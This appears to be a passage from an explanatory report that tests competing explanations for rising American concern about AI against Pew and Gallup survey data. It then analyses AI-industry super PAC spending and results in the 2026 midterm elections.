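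Some of the industry's critics share this explanation, even though it conveniently clears Amodei of blame. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research center critical of the industry, calls public distrust appropriate because people have learned from a decade of "tech-enabled crises." She disagrees with Amodei about the remedy and wants lawmakers to stop relying on companies to regulate themselves. She also notes that OpenAI tends to support rules only for future or very powerful systems, which would leave out the products it already sells.

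A third explanation is that AI has done real harm or plainly threatens to. Woods, who stresses trust, also says people's fears are "not unfounded," citing companies that promote AI as a way to cut staff and parents who are suing over their children's deaths.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Decades of distrust | Distrustful people worry more, and concern rises when trust falls |
| Executives' warnings | Concern jumps after well-publicized warnings and focuses on the dangers executives describe |
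| Actual harm | Concern rises most among people AI has hurt, and about the things that hurt them |

Trust in companies and government had been low for many years, so distrust can't by itself explain why concern about AI rose when it did. Woods cites Pew figures showing that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. Nearly all of that rise came in the eight months after December 2022, when the figure was still 38%.

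Falling trust can't account for much of the latest rise in concern either. Suppose that in 2025, 10% of people who trusted businesses with AI and 40% of people who didn't thought AI did more harm than good. With 31% trusting businesses, the total is 0.31 × 10 + 0.69 × 40 ≈ 31%, which matches Gallup's result for that year. If trust then falls to 27% and nothing else changes, the total becomes

$$0.27 \times 10 + 0.73 \times 40 \approx 32\%$$

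The actual figure for 2026 was 39%. Most of the increase must have come from people who became more negative without switching from trust to distrust. Some of them may have gone from a little trust to none, as many young adults did, a change this calculation doesn't count.

Amodei could reply that distrust explains how Americans reacted to AI once something made them pay attention. That claim is easier to defend, but it requires another explanation for what set off the reaction.

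Warnings about AI are one possible explanation for public concern. The 2023 jump in concern coincided with an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and with the statement on extinction, but ChatGPT was also spreading at the time, so the timing fits other explanations equally well. Experiments show that articles about AI's risks can lower people's opinion of it. But in September 2026, the most widely read warnings yet barely changed the general measures of opinion. People also worry about things that executives seldom stress. In the Pew survey, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure, while 3% thought AI would make it more secure.

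The evidence for actual harm is strongest for data centers, where opponents cited electricity and water and opposition grew much faster than dislike of AI. Young adults may be another case, since they are the most likely to be looking for a first job. The share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, according to Gallup. The belief that AI does more harm than good also rose most among them.

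For most people, though, the harm is still expected rather than experienced. About half of American adults used chatbots in early 2026, up from a third in 2024. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said they hurt it. People's direct experience of AI was therefore mostly good or neutral, while their expectations for society worsened.

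That is a problem for both Amodei's remedy and the theory that harm is the cause, since personal benefits haven't won the public over so far. But a cure for a major cancer would be a very different benefit from faster emails, and nobody can test yet whether it would win people over.

No single explanation has had all its predictions confirmed. Most likely, ChatGPT made AI hard to ignore, and people who already distrusted AI companies and regulators were quick to believe bad news about AI. Rising electricity bills and warnings about AI then gave them specific things to fear.

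### Money from AI companies in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their leaders spent heavily on the midterms, which gave people a new reason for suspicion. Much of the money went through *super PACs*, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not donate to candidates or coordinate with them.

*The AI factions*, a Higher Ground Institute guide (Gage, 2026), reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million. Groups that favor lighter regulation spent $27.9 million of that. The largest, Leading the Future, received $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

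Groups that favor stricter rules or campaign against the industry's influence spent more, $44.4 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind one of their networks, Public First, and Amodei donated to its super PACs.

These totals cover only spending that groups had reported to federal election officials by November 6, and they depend on what counts as AI money. Landymore (2026), in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*, reports that Leading the Future alone had raised $140 million. He also counts more than $445 million that Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, gave to Republican campaigns. Musk has many other political interests, so most of that money may have had little to do with AI.

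The two sides' spending could raise different suspicions. Voters who learn that investors are paying to elect opponents of regulation may worry more about AI, because the people who profit from it seem to be buying off its regulators. If they learn instead that Anthropic is paying to elect supporters of regulation, they may decide that its warnings are part of a business plan and discount them. Those who hear about both may conclude that AI companies are trying to control Congress.

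Landymore describes a survey of over 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC. A quarter said they would switch parties to support a candidate who took a strong stand against AI companies and data centers. An official at a super PAC allied with the group behind the survey said that AI money was more toxic to voters than money from Wall Street, cryptocurrency or AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby.

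There are good reasons to doubt that so many people would change their votes. Guardrails Action, which ran the survey, campaigns against AI money in politics. Respondents can also disapprove of a donor without giving anything up, but switching parties means giving up everything else they want from their own. In November, most Republicans opposed having a data center nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans.

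The question also describes super PACs donating to a candidate, which they can't legally do. They buy their own advertisements, and many viewers won't know who paid. As Landymore describes it, the question also left out whether the money came from supporters or opponents of regulation. That distinction matters even for the survey's sponsor, since Gage lists AI-industry employees among the donors to the sponsor's allied super PAC, Guardrails Alliance.

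### Why the results can't show that the money backfired

The election results may reflect a strong year for Democrats, who took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and not only voters' desire to punish the industry. Leading the Future lost the Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina. Guardrails Alliance and another group, Tomorrow Together, defeated all 10 of their targets, nine of whom were Republicans. Gage counts 11 because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio.

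Party explains the results much better than the source of the money does. The table shows how many of the candidates backed by each network won, counting only those Gage names. It leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats, which she doesn't list individually.

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (lighter regulation) | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
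| Public First (stricter rules) | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Candidates backed by Public First, which supports stricter rules, won five of nine races, and those backed by Leading the Future won one of four. The difference may reflect party rather than the popularity of stricter rules, because every Democrat won and all but one of the Republicans lost, whichever network backed them. In Florida's 25th district, where the networks supported opposing candidates, the Democrat won with Leading the Future's support. Gage also cautions that the effects of the money are hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

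Even in a year without a wave, the results would be hard to interpret because the groups choose which candidates to support. They can build an impressive record by backing candidates who are already winning, but to change the outcome they have to enter close races, many of which they will lose. In either case, their record doesn't show what would have happened without the money.

Researchers could measure the suspicion directly by working with a group already sending campaign mail. They could name the funder prominently in the mail to a random half of the households, include only the usual small print for the rest, and then ask both halves about the candidate and about AI. If they named Anthropic in some letters and Andreessen in others, they could also see whether voters distrust all AI money or only money spent against regulation.
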